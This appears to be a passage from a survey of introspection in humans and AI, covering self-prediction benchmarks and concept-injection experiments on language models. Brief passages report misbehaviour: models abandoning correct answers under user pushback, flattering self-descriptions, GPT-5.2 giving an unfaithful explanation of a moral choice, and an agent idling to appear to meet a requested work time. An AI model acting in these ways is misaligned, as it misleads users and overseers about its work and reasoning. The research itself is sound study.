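Carruthers argues in his 2011 book *The Opacity of Mind* that people know their own beliefs and decisions in much the same way as they know other people's. On his account, people interpret themselves with the same mental faculty they use to interpret others. They have more evidence about themselves, because they can use their inner speech and mental images as well as their behaviour. This interpretation is fast and unconscious, so its results feel like direct knowledge.

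The best evidence for this comes from people who confidently give wrong explanations for their actions. Surgeons have treated severe epilepsy by cutting the main connection between the two halves of the brain. In one experiment, researchers showed the word "walk" only to the right half of such a patient's brain. The patient stood up. The left half of his brain, which controls speech, hadn't received the word, and he explained that he was going to get a drink. Carruthers thinks that people use the same faculty when they are right about themselves. The cases show that people interpret themselves and can't always tell when they are doing it, but they don't rule out a more direct route to self-knowledge that works when the brain is intact.

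A self-interpreting machine would need a theory of how minds work and a record of its own behaviour. Unless some of its evidence was private, it would have no *privileged access*, meaning self-knowledge that an outsider with the same public evidence couldn't match. Its mistakes about itself would be plausible stories, and would probably resemble its mistakes about others.

### Telling the accounts apart in a machine

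Kammerer and Frankish point out that two people's reports about their minds can differ because their mental states differ, they introspect differently, or they describe the results differently. They suggest looking for people who perform equally well on a task, such as recognising shapes, but describe their experience of it differently. With a machine, experimenters can also alter its internal states and its records separately. The table applies this method to each account.

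| Account | What the machine needs | Typical error | Revealing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner perception | A monitor that its internal states affect directly | It misreads a state, or reports one that has gone | Switch off the monitor and see whether self-reports fail while other abilities remain |
| Higher-order thought | Concepts of mental states, and thoughts about itself that those states trigger | It applies the wrong concept, or attributes to itself a state it doesn't have | Teach it a new concept of one of its states and see whether it can then report differences that it missed before |
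| Transparency | The ability to answer questions about the world | It reports a fresh conclusion, not the state that guides its behaviour | Alter what guides its behaviour but not its answers about the world, and see whether its self-reports stay the same |
| Making up one's mind | The ability to settle a question by reasons and stick to the answer | Its conclusion doesn't control what it does | See whether its answer governs later actions and changes only for good reasons |
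| Self-interpretation | A theory of minds and evidence of its own behaviour | It gives a plausible but false explanation | Falsify the record of its behaviour and see whether its self-reports follow the record |

None of these tests is decisive alone, because a machine may use several methods. A robot could monitor its confidence, answer questions about its beliefs by looking at the world, and interpret its own behaviour to explain its motives. Concept injection, which adds the activation pattern of a known concept to a model's internal state, tests whether that state directly affects the model's self-reports. A machine that failed such a test might still know its beliefs by following Byrne's rule.

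Kammerer and Frankish classify possible kinds of introspection by how directly they depend on the states they represent, how far they use concepts, and how much the system can change how its introspection works. Some combinations seem to have no human example. For instance, a creature might have a mechanism that monitors its behaviour for signs of emotion and makes it see the colour red when it is angry. The process would be indirect, like self-interpretation, but would produce a sensation.

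A machine might also sort its states into unfamiliar categories. It could, for example, introspect how much energy a thought uses, which people can't do. Kammerer and Frankish imagine a "controller" that introspects only what it is able to do. Where a person would notice that they remember the code for their bank card, the controller would notice that it can withdraw money. Systems that communicate mainly with other machines would have little reason to develop human categories, so asking them about "beliefs" and "feelings" might not reveal what they know about themselves. Such systems might also benefit from having several independent monitors of the same process, so that they could still monitor it if an attacker disabled one.

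### Noticing one's own mistakes

Perlis argues in *Consciousness as Self-Function* (1997) that to correct its errors, an agent needs to represent itself. Suppose you see that John has grey hair and conclude that he is old, then learn that he is 25. To recognise your mistake, you have to distinguish John from your belief about John. The belief is in you, and you can change it without changing John.

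Young children have trouble with this distinction. In a study that Perlis cites, children saw a closed sweet box and said it contained sweets. The experimenter then showed them that it contained pencils and asked what they had thought was inside before it was opened. Three-year-olds said "pencils", while four-year-olds remembered their mistake. Perlis allows that the younger children may simply have forgotten what they first thought.

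The distinction has a practical use for a planner. If the delivery robot replaces "the lift is broken" with "the lift works", its picture of the building is correct again. But unless it also records that it previously believed the lift was broken, it can't learn that its lift sensor is often wrong.

Perlis thinks that some tasks require a stronger kind of self-reference. His robot Ralph has a broken arm and must order a new one within 24 hours. To meet the deadline, Ralph has to track how long it spends deciding how to order the arm. But tracking also takes time, so Ralph has to track that too, and so on. The reply that stopped the regress of conscious states doesn't help here, because even an unconscious monitor at the top uses up time, and Ralph will miscalculate if it leaves that out.

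Perlis's solution is for Ralph to treat all its reasoning as one process that includes the timekeeping. Suppose the decision itself takes 54 minutes, and Ralph spends a tenth of its total time on timekeeping. The total *T* then satisfies

$$T=54+0.1\,T$$

so *T* is 60 minutes. This is a fixed point, and Ralph doesn't have to work through an endless series of monitors to find it.

In Perlis's definition, an agent *strongly* refers to itself when it models an action, the modelling is part of that action, and the model includes this fact. "I am now speaking English" is an everyday example. He admits that the definition isn't precise, and he knew of nobody who had tried to build such a machine. He also proposes that consciousness consists of strong self-reference. Ralph's deadline doesn't support that proposal, because a simple alarm that interrupted all of Ralph's reasoning after an hour would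 also get the arm ordered on time.

### Orders of self

*No Selves, No Consciousness* (Bennett, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of self-representation, each of which enables a different ability. Bennett aims here to prove that certain kinds of behaviour require them, and connects them with human-like consciousness in other work.

A *first-order self* distinguishes what an agent does from what it only observes. If a door opens, the agent needs to know whether it pushed the door before it can learn what pushing does. Formally, the self is a representation present in every episode where the agent intervenes and absent from those where it only observes.

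A *second-order self* includes a model of how someone else will interpret the agent. Suppose a speaker has to tell a listener whether the answer is 0 or 1, but half of all listeners reverse whatever they hear. The speaker knows the answer but succeeds only half the time. If it can first send a test signal and see how the listener reads it, it can succeed every time. In Bennett's simulations, which used larger sets of signals, speakers who assumed that the listener would interpret signals as in training succeeded 18.5% of the time. Two well-chosen test signals raised this to 92.6%. An agent can therefore know its own state accurately and still fail to report it. This is one reason to test introspection with more than one kind of answer.

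A *third-order self* binds the agent's future self. In Bennett's trust game, one player decides whether to trust another, who can then exploit that trust. Both know that the second player would gain by exploiting it, so the first doesn't trust the second. A costless promise doesn't help, because the second player would break it. But if the second player can give up some of its payoff to remove its option of exploiting the first, and the first can see this, trust becomes rational. In the simulations, costless promises never produced trust. Binding produced it in 44% of games that lasted one round and 95% of games that lasted five, because the player gives up the payoff only once and benefits in every round. Promises did work to some extent when some players were honest by nature.

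Bennett contrasts this with the self-prediction of Meulemans and colleagues' embedded agents. A planner may predict with complete accuracy that it will exploit the other player, but that gives the other player no reason to trust it. Bennett also states that making the binding move requires a third-order self, which seems too strong as a claim about behaviour alone. A safe with a time lock restricts what it can do later without representing anyone. The planner needs a model of the other player's expectations to work out why binding itself would be worthwhile. It also has to make the restriction visible, because the other player would have no more reason than before to trust a planner that had secretly rewritten itself to keep its promises.

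## How well trained systems predict their own behaviour

A large language model is a policy in the sense used so far, since it assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word based on the text it has seen. Experimenters can ask a model in plain language what it would do, then run it and check. They can also ask a second model with the same evidence what the first would do, a comparison needed to support any claim of privileged access.

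### Two models predict the same model

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, asked models to predict properties of their answers to hypothetical prompts, such as the second character of the answer or whether they would pick the more wealth-seeking option. The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning. Because the questions asked for a property of the answer, a model couldn't succeed just by responding to the prompt as usual.

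At first the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as if they had always guessed the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then *fine-tuned* (further trained) each model on examples of its own behaviour. They also fine-tuned a second model on the same number and mix of examples of the first model's behaviour, and tested both on kinds of prompt that neither had trained on.

| Model to predict | Accuracy of the model itself | Accuracy of the other model |
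|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |

GPT-4o was the more capable model overall, but it predicted Llama's behaviour less accurately than Llama did. More data didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

In a second experiment, Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and trained it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which also changed how it answered other prompts. Without new training in self-prediction, it predicted its new answer 35.4% of the time and its old one 21.7% of the time on prompts where its answer had changed. A model that had only memorised facts about itself should have kept predicting the old answers.

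Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. Asked for the second letter of its completion of "Near the summits of Mount", a model might first work out internally that it would write "Fuji", then pick out the "u". This doesn't lead to an infinite regress, because the simulated answer isn't itself a self-prediction. Self-simulation would also explain why the models couldn't predict properties of their longer answers, such as the sentiment of a film review, the name of the main character in a story, or the length of a reply. A long answer depends on many words that the model hasn't yet produced, and a single pass through the network probably can't simulate them all. This is a serious limitation for a planner, which mostly needs to predict long sequences of its own actions.

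The advantage also disappeared on a task of practical importance, predicting whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would change the model's answer. Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%. Training in self-prediction didn't clearly help models coordinate with copies of themselves either.

### The objection from similarity

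Llama and GPT-4o differ in their training data and design, so each might predict the other poorly for that reason alone. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) argue in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* that a fair test needs a second model that closely resembles the one it is predicting. They tested 21 open models, including versions of the same model that differed only in the random numbers their training started from.

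One study measured each model's preference between paired sentences, such as a grammatical one and an ungrammatical one, in two ways. The direct measure compared the probabilities that the model gave to the two sentences. The other measure was the model's answer when asked which sentence was better English. If models have privileged access to their own probabilities, a model's answers should match its own direct preferences more closely than they match those of a nearly identical model.

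The correlation between models' answers and their behaviour never rose above 0.25, even when both came from the same model. A model's answers matched the behaviour of its near twins about as well as its own. They matched unrelated models less well, as one would expect from similarity alone. A second experiment, on which of two words better continued a text, gave the same result, even with nonsense sentences that have no correct continuation.

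This result shows that when a model predicts itself better than a different model can, that is weak evidence of self-access. It doesn't refute Binder and colleagues, because Song and colleagues asked different questions and tested models that hadn't been trained in self-prediction. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) takes the middle position that a model has special access to the concepts it has learned, and that this helps it model itself, but that the results don't show it is aware of its own processing. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, similarly accept that self-simulation would involve privileged access, but point out that a model can run its usual computation without representing any of its internal states as its own.

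### Guessing one's own temperature

The second critique concerns *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words from its probabilities. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) describe a model that correctly inferred its own temperature and count this as a minimal example of introspection. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) discuss a version in which the model writes a sentence about elephants and then judges from the sentence whether its temperature is high or low.

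Song and colleagues compare this to taking a sleeping person's temperature and showing them the thermometer when they wake up. The person can then correctly report whether they have a fever, but so could anyone else who read the thermometer. They propose that a system introspects only if its way of learning about its internal states is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

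One study tested two GPT and two Gemini models. The models nearly always reported a high temperature when asked to write a "crazy" sentence and a low one when asked for a "factual" sentence, whatever the real setting. In a second test, each model judged the temperature used for its own sentences and for those of the other models. It did no better than chance on either, and no better on its own sentences than on the others'.

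Temperature is a hard test because it affects the choice of words only after the network has calculated their probabilities, so the network can't detect it directly. A model may still have an advantage over an outsider, because it could compare the chosen words with the probabilities it gave them and detect when too many were unlikely, but these models apparently didn't do this.

### Me, Myself, and π

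Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, tested self-prediction without fine-tuning. Their benchmark has four tasks:

- predicting a particular word of one's own answer, such as the third;
- predicting how one would settle an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it at length;
- working out which of several similar prompts led to a text one has written;
- writing clues to a secret word, which a fresh copy of the same model then has to guess.

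Llama 3.3 70B had the best score on the first task, at 60.4%. On the third task, most models scored between 36% and 47%, though Grok 4.1 Fast reached 60.7%. The paper describes five candidate prompts for this task, but the instruction it prints lists only three, so guessing would score either 20% or 33%. Nearly every model scored above 90% with the clues, so that task hardly separates them. Models that did well on one task often did not do well on another, which is evidence against a single general ability to know oneself.

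On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (*p* = 0.021). But none of the other models closely matched the one being predicted, as they came from different families or were different sizes, so the objection from similarity applies here too. A fresh copy of a model may guess a secret word from the model's clues just because it makes the same associations.

The experiment with ethical dilemmas comes closest to planning. Before reasoning about a dilemma, GPT 5.2 predicted the probabilities it would give the two options afterwards. These predictions were closer to its later answers than its immediate answers were. AlphaZero's network similarly estimates which moves a search will favour. Naphade and colleagues' conclusion that models have hidden access to their long-term policy seems too strong, because GPT 5.2 might have predicted what any careful reasoner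 would decide. The experiment with GPT 5.2 included no outside predictor to rule this out.

### Habits, not single answers

A planner may need to know how often it gives in to pressure or breaks a rule, not just what it would answer to one prompt. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured such habits in 12 models on nine evaluations. One evaluation measured how often a model dropped a correct answer when a user objected, in each school or university subject. They then correlated the measured rates with several kinds of prediction, where a correlation of 1 would mean perfect prediction of where the rate is higher or lower.

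| Source of the prediction | Correlation with measured behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, shown its own record in other conditions | 0.19 |
| Another model, shown the same record | 0.28 |
| The model, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, asked the same about "capable AI agents in general" | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, from the exact questions | 0.35 |
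| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Models predicted their own behaviour no better when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. Using the word "you" in the question mainly made the answers more flattering. The experiment detected no advantage for frontier models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) over smaller ones. The models do differ in their habits, especially in tasks where they use tools and follow a company's policies, so they had distinctive behaviour to predict.

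Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models, each on records of its own behaviour. The models learned to predict the habits they were trained on. But in a practical case of the fixed-point problem, the training changed those habits, so their predictions partly described how they behaved before fine-tuning.

Reporting a habit across many situations is harder than Binder and colleagues' task. One suggested reason is that the network computes a single short answer in one pass, so training can connect a report to that computation, whereas a habit is a feature of the whole policy and isn't represented in any single pass.

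Training can still make a model better at predicting itself without giving it any special access. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied whether models can predict how editing a prompt would change their behaviour. For instance, Gemma misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". Models trained on many such experiments got much better at predicting how new edits would affect them. But when two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, were each trained on data about themselves and about the other, each predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own.

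The best evidence that trained systems can predict their own behaviour comes from their explanations. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models to make judgements, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain them. Other models then tried to predict what the first model would say about a slightly different case. They made between 11% and 37% fewer errors when they saw the explanation. A model's own explanation also helped more than one from a different model that had given the same answer, even when that model was stronger.

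However, giving the same answer to one question is a loose standard of similarity, because two models can agree about one patient for different reasons. The outsider's explanation will then mislead. Some self-explanations were also misleading. GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men when swerving would have killed four women. Its explanation was that it was following a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the sexes were reversed.

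### Describing behaviour that nobody described

Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that models they had fine-tuned to behave in certain ways could describe those behaviours, even though the training never described them. Models trained to choose the riskier of two options described themselves as risk-seeking, and models trained to write insecure code could report that their code was insecure.

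Song and colleagues offer a simpler explanation in their grammar study. A model's pretraining text may already connect unsafe code with people admitting that they write it. If so, the new training could make such admissions more likely without the model examining its own behaviour.

An experiment by Dillon Plunkett and colleagues, which Singh and colleagues discuss, makes it less likely, in at least one case, that models' reports about themselves come from associations in ordinary text. Plunkett's team trained models to make choices using randomly generated weights for different features, and the models could then report those weights fairly accurately. Ordinary text can't link the choices to weights that had only just been generated. But the models may have stored facts about themselves during training, and so may have been recalling how they choose rather than observing themselves choosing.

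These results may be compatible with Blandfort and Pawar's. Fine-tuning on one narrow behaviour makes a concentrated change to a model. Karvonen and colleagues report that tools for reading a model's internal activity often work on behaviours trained in this way, but did not help predict the ordinary behaviours in their study. Models' own reports may likewise be more accurate for behaviours trained in this way than for ordinary ones.

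### Foreseeing success and failure

An agent that can decline a task needs to know how likely it is to succeed. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) defines this as the probability that an agent built on a particular model will complete the task, given what is known at the time. The estimate can come from another copy of the model with different instructions, so it is a forecast about agents built on that model, not necessarily about the agent making the estimate.

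Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks before trying it. Every model was overconfident, but most did better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail.

They then offered the models a series of nine contracts. A model earned $1 for solving a task it accepted and lost $1 for failing. If its chance of success is *p*, a contract is worth

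$$p-(1-p)=2p-1$$

dollars, so it should accept only when *p* is above one half. Barkan and colleagues chose the tasks so that each model would succeed at half of them. A model that accepted everything would therefore break even, while one with perfect foresight would earn 50 cents per contract on average. Most of the models' choices made sense given their estimates, but the estimates were too high. A model that puts *p* at 0.8 when it is really 0.5 expects to earn 60 cents from a contract that is worth nothing.

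Some models learned from failure. Claude Sonnet 3.5 began to accept only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose, although its stated confidence fell much less than its acceptance rate. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and continued to make almost no profit.

Agents' forecasts of their own success do not always improve as they get further into a task. Barkan and colleagues gave ten models 500 real software problems and asked for a new estimate of the chance of success after every use of a tool. Only four models were significantly better at telling success from failure at the end than at the start, and the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went along. These models are now old, and the result may not hold for the strongest current agents.

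Training can correct much of the overconfidence. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded an agent for stating, at each step, a confidence that matched the eventual result. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, the average gap between its confidence and its success rate fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. From its first step, the trained agent could recognise which tasks it would fail, but it was much worse at telling which of several attempts at the same task would fail. It had therefore learned mainly how hard different tasks were for it, which an outsider could learn from the same results, and less about whether a particular attempt would succeed.

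### Forecasting time and cost

*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested more recent agents on 222 tasks, some lasting many hours. Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra mostly overestimated how long they would take, whereas people tend to underestimate.

After a run, the agents also had to estimate how long it had taken. A language model has no internal clock, so it has to work this out from the record of the run. Removing information about time from the record increased Sol's typical error fivefold and nearly doubled Fable's. An agent that depends on its record this way has no obvious advantage over someone else who reads it.

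Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also asked each agent to work for a set time. Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of its runs, Sol in 39% and Fable in 4%. When they asked for 16 times as long on the same task, Astra worked about 12 times as long and Fable less than twice as long. This tests control as much as prediction, because an agent that can watch a clock can make "I will work for an hour" true by continuing until the hour is up. It can also stop working and wait for the time to pass. In 14 of 158 Astra runs that the researchers examined, the agent appeared to finish and then slept.

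Planners can also use predictions of what a task will cost. Providers usually charge by the *token*, a word or piece of a word that the model reads or writes. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) had coding agents predict their token use beforehand. It concludes that their estimates could give early warning of an expensive run, but not a precise figure. Forecasts can become more accurate during a run. *TokenCast* (2026), which uses a separate forecasting method, gives an example in which GPT-5.4 repaired a program in 21 steps, using 243,371 tokens. After some of the program's tests had passed at step 15, the forecast was within 4% of that total.

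### Plans inside an answer

A model may also prepare for later words without being able to report it. In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. When the first line ended in "grab it", the model's internal activity represented the word "rabbit" before it began the second line. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". The early activity therefore helped determine the words that came later.

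Karvonen and colleagues mention a similar 2026 result from a tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. They add that someone could have guessed from the finished couplet alone that the model planned its rhyme. The "rabbit" experiment is stronger evidence of planning than such a guess, because the researchers changed the plan and observed the effect.

This is good evidence of planning, but the representation of "rabbit" is closer to an intention than to a forecast, because it helps cause the model to write the word. The model also does not need to represent *itself* as about to write "rabbit". It can use an intermediate result without representing that result as its own, as in mental arithmetic.

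### Robots that model their bodies

Some robots learn an explicit model of their own bodies and plan with it. In 2006, Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson described a four-legged robot that moved its motors, compared its sensor readings with what various possible bodies would produce, and used the best match to plan how to walk. After they removed part of a leg, it revised the model and found a new way of walking. In 2022, Lipson's group trained a network on camera images of a robot arm. Given the arm's joint angles and a point in space, the network predicts whether the arm would occupy that point, which let the robot plan movements around an obstacle. Both models take the robot's movements as inputs, so they belong to its world model and don't predict which movements it will choose.

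### Separating self-access from similarity

A better test would train models to predict themselves, as Binder and colleagues did, and compare near twins, as Song and colleagues did in their grammar study. Neither study did both. Developers could make two versions of a model, A and B, that differ only in their random starting points, and train both on the same record of A's behaviour. They would then ask both to predict A's answers to new prompts that A and B answer differently, and repeat the process with fresh copies and B's behaviour. If each version predicts itself better than the other version predicts it, neither greater ability nor better evidence can explain both results.

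Even very similar models aren't identical, so a small advantage for A in predicting itself could still come from similarity. The developers could add less similar models and plot how accurately each one predicts A against how closely it resembles A. If similarity explains the whole advantage, A's accuracy about itself should fit the trend set by the other models. Privileged access would put it above that trend. The other models would need as much computing time as A, and the developers would have to measure A's behaviour again after the training, in case the training had changed it.

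An exact copy of A, given the same prompt, would predict A's answers as well as A does, so such tests can't distinguish self-access from perfect similarity when the questions are about a fixed policy. A test can distinguish them only if it concerns something that is true of one run but not of the copy's run, and that the text doesn't reveal. Concept injection creates such a difference by altering the internal state of one copy while both copies read the same words.

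## Whether language models detect their own internal states

Concept injection changes a model's *activations* (the lists of numbers each layer produces for each token) without changing its input text. A model that correctly reports the change therefore has information about its current state that a reader of the conversation lacks.

### Concept injection, step by step

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic ran this experiment on nine Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Lindsey first found the activation pattern for a known concept. For "bread", this meant prompting a model with "Tell me about bread", recording the activations in one layer just before the reply, and subtracting the average activations for other words. The resulting vector *v* roughly captures what is specific to bread. Adding it to a model's activations tends to make the model talk about bread.

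The model then reads that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its network. The researcher asks whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. From just before this question until the end of the reply, the experimenter replaces the activations *h* in one layer with

$$h+\alpha v$$

where α is the strength of the injection. In control trials the text is the same and α is 0.

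A trial counts as a success only if the reply is coherent and the model reports detecting an injected concept before correctly naming it. The order matters because the injection makes the model likely to write the word. A model that has just written "bread" for no reason can infer from its own text that something is wrong, as could anyone else reading it. In one failed trial, the model denied detecting anything and described its mental state as its "typical amphitheaters", then noticed the odd word and changed its answer.

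The wording of the question also matters. If a researcher asks a model what it is thinking about, the model can begin "I am thinking about" and the injected pattern can supply the next word, even if the model has detected nothing. If the researcher instead asks whether anything is unusual, a correct "yes" seems to require a further step, because a pattern for bread, for example, has no obvious connection with the word "yes". The model would have to infer from the pattern that something is unusual.

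Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding on about 20% of trials. The injection had to be the right strength and at the right layer, about two thirds of the way through the network. Models failed to detect weaker injections, and stronger ones took over the reply. For example, a model injected with "dust" reported seeing a speck of dust. In some replies, the model denied the injection while showing its effect, as when one injected with "ocean" added that the ocean was calm. Opus 4.1 rarely succeeded without an explanation of the experiment. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised yes answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 replies showed any sign of recognising the concept.

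### Replications in open models

Researchers outside Anthropic can't alter Claude's activations, so they have repeated the experiment on models with public weights. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 concepts into two of the largest of these models. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) used 500 concepts and worked mostly with the smaller Gemma 3 27B.

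| Model | Reports an injection | Also names the concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | – | about 20% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, refusals removed | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B before chat training | about 40% | – | 42.3% |

The figures for Qwen and Llama are the best from any layer, and Qwen's two figures come from different layers. Gemma's detection rate rose to about 39% when Macar and colleagues doubled the injection strength.

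The last row shows that, before chat training, Gemma reported an injection about as often when there was none as when there was one, so its answers carried no information. In the row above it, the researchers had removed the direction in the activations that makes the model refuse requests. Macar and colleagues suspect that chat training trains models to deny having thoughts, which also suppresses correct reports. As further support, they trained a single vector and added it to every run, which raised detection by 75 percentage points on concepts they had not used in training, with no false alarms. The rates in the table may therefore be low partly because chat training makes models less likely to answer yes.

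### Saying yes to everything

Injection might simply make a model more likely to answer "yes". In one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, this explains the whole effect. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) found in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* that injection moved the model towards "yes" just as much when they asked it whether humans can breathe underwater.

Larger models pass this test. When Lindsey injected the same patterns into Opus 4.1, it did not answer yes to unrelated questions any more often, and Lederman and Mahowald found little general bias towards answering yes in their models. But when they asked Qwen stranger questions under injection, it claimed to feel as though it had hands in 29% of coherent replies at one setting. At many layers, Qwen was also as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. Lederman and Mahowald therefore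 based their later experiments on layers where Qwen said yes more often about itself.

Macar and colleagues tested whether detection depends only on how far an injection pushes the model along a single "yes" direction. If it did, a vector and its opposite could not both trigger a report. They took pairs of easily detected concepts, subtracted one concept's vector from the other's, and injected the difference in both directions. Both directions triggered reports in 23.3% of pairs, so a push towards "yes" may contribute to detection but can't explain all of it.

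### Noticing that something happened

Qwen often detected an injection but named the wrong concept. In 74.8% of the wrong answers that named a specific concept, it said "apple". Lederman and Mahowald argue that the models detect a disturbance without detecting its content, then guess. When they made the model say the injected word before the question, correct naming improved more than detection. When they stopped the injection at the end of the question, detection hardly changed, but at later layers the model mentioned the concept much less often. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply, whereas correct names could take more than 40. The continuing injection seems to have eventually made the model produce the right word.

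Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found more information about which concept had been injected. They injected a concept while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed the first turn of a conversation, then removed it before asking whether the model detected an injection. The model could therefore use only the traces left in its stored activations. The injection raised its probability of saying yes only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the model was also given a document explaining how a model might access such traces, the injection raised that probability from 0.8% to 39.9%.

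They then gave the model a list of nine concepts and read its preferred answer from a late layer. Under the best prompt, that answer was correct 99.9% of the time for "programming" and 89% for "death", but never for "cats" or "bread". A mechanism that detected only a disturbance, and not its content, couldn't identify the concept. Lederman and Mahowald reply that an injection may leave a concept more active without the model recognising that it was injected. The document's role is also unclear, because a vaguer question preceded by meaningless filler text worked even better, and the same document made detection worse in Llama 3.3 70B.

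Singh and colleagues tested whether models detect changes to their activations or only notice that something is odd. They added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept, but nothing was injected into its activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had passed the usual test, often reported an injection in these trials. When the researchers added "the text was manipulated" as a possible answer, neither model could reliably distinguish manipulated prompts from injections.

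This is good evidence that these models fail to identify where a disturbance comes from. It doesn't show that they lack access to the disturbance, since a person can notice a ringing sound without knowing whether it comes from the room or their own ears. Singh and colleagues accept that a real inner monitor could fail to identify a signal's source. In another of Lindsey's tests, the Claude models could to some extent separate the text they were reading from an injected word. They could copy a sentence exactly and, when asked, name an unrelated word that Lindsey had injected while they read it. But naming a word that is already active is easy, and the yes-or-no question was meant to avoid that kind of report.

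### Finding the place that changed

Asking a model *where* a change occurred, rather than whether one occurred, avoids any bias towards answering yes. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, showed eight models two sentences and disturbed the activations for one of the sentences, either by adding random noise or by using *dropout*, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero. Neither has any meaning that could steer the model towards a particular word. All eight models could identify the disturbed sentence with around 80% accuracy or better, and most reached 100%. At the same strengths, they still answered questions such as which sentence was about animals, so they weren't simply choosing the disturbed sentence regardless of the question.

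Detecting a change to internal states may be easier than it sounds. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, trained a simple classifier to identify which of nine sentences had been altered, using the activations at the point where the model would answer. In an untrained network, the classifier was right 37.2% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. After a small part of the training, the classifier reached 98.3%, while the model's own answers were still at chance. By the end of this training, before any chat training, the model itself reached 89.6%. The network's design therefore carries a trace of the change forward, and the model learns to use it. The model doesn't need a general ability to inspect its own processing to read such a trace. The ability also depended heavily on the set-up, and accuracy fell to 37.7% when Rubin and colleagues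 made the change six layers later.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) set models the harder task of saying which of ten tokens had received a concept vector, or answering "none". The three models averaged between 44% and 66% on concepts chosen because models located them well. Random vectors of the same size gave results below chance. Models that can find noise spread over a whole sentence may therefore miss an equally meaningless change to one token, so they don't have a general detector for disturbances.

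### The circuit behind a report

Macar and colleagues traced how an injection leads Gemma to answer "yes". Soon after the injected layer, a very large number of components respond to the injection, each sensitive to particular kinds of change. These *evidence carriers* suppress a smaller group of *gates* in later layers. The gates normally make the answer "no" more likely, so the model can report an injection when the evidence carriers suppress them enough.

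To test this, the researchers reset the most important gates to their normal activity during trials with an injection. The detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. They also started the model's reply with a statement that it had detected a concept, then checked whether it could still name the concept. Resetting the gates reduced correct naming by less, from 57.7% to 46.2%. Detecting an injection and identifying the concept therefore rely on largely different parts of the network.

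Macar and colleagues analysed the network using a separately trained approximation of some of its parts, which may not match the original exactly. Zou and colleagues avoided this problem by studying *attention heads*, which move information between tokens. They found a similar division in three families of models. A group of 32 "gate heads" affects whether a model reports a change, and one or two "router heads" help select the position. When they redirected the router heads to a different token, the model's most common answer was that token's label. Resetting the gate heads suppressed reports even when the router heads still held the location.

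### When the ability appears in training

Macar and colleagues tested public checkpoints of OLMo 3.1 32B to find out when yes-or-no detection arises. After its initial training on text, and after further training to imitate good answers, the model did not distinguish trials with an injection from those without one. It first did so after *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, and its false alarms fell to almost zero. Training on comparisons about almost any subject had this effect, unlike training only on the better answers.

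The ability to locate a disturbance appears earlier, before any chat training. Fornasiere and colleagues found it at that stage in the same model, and Rubin and colleagues found it in a related one. These results are compatible if the initial training teaches a model to compare places in the text, while DPO teaches it to answer "no" unless the evidence is strong. The gates fit this explanation, because Macar and colleagues found that their characteristic response was much weaker in Gemma before chat training.

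### Whether the model meant to say it

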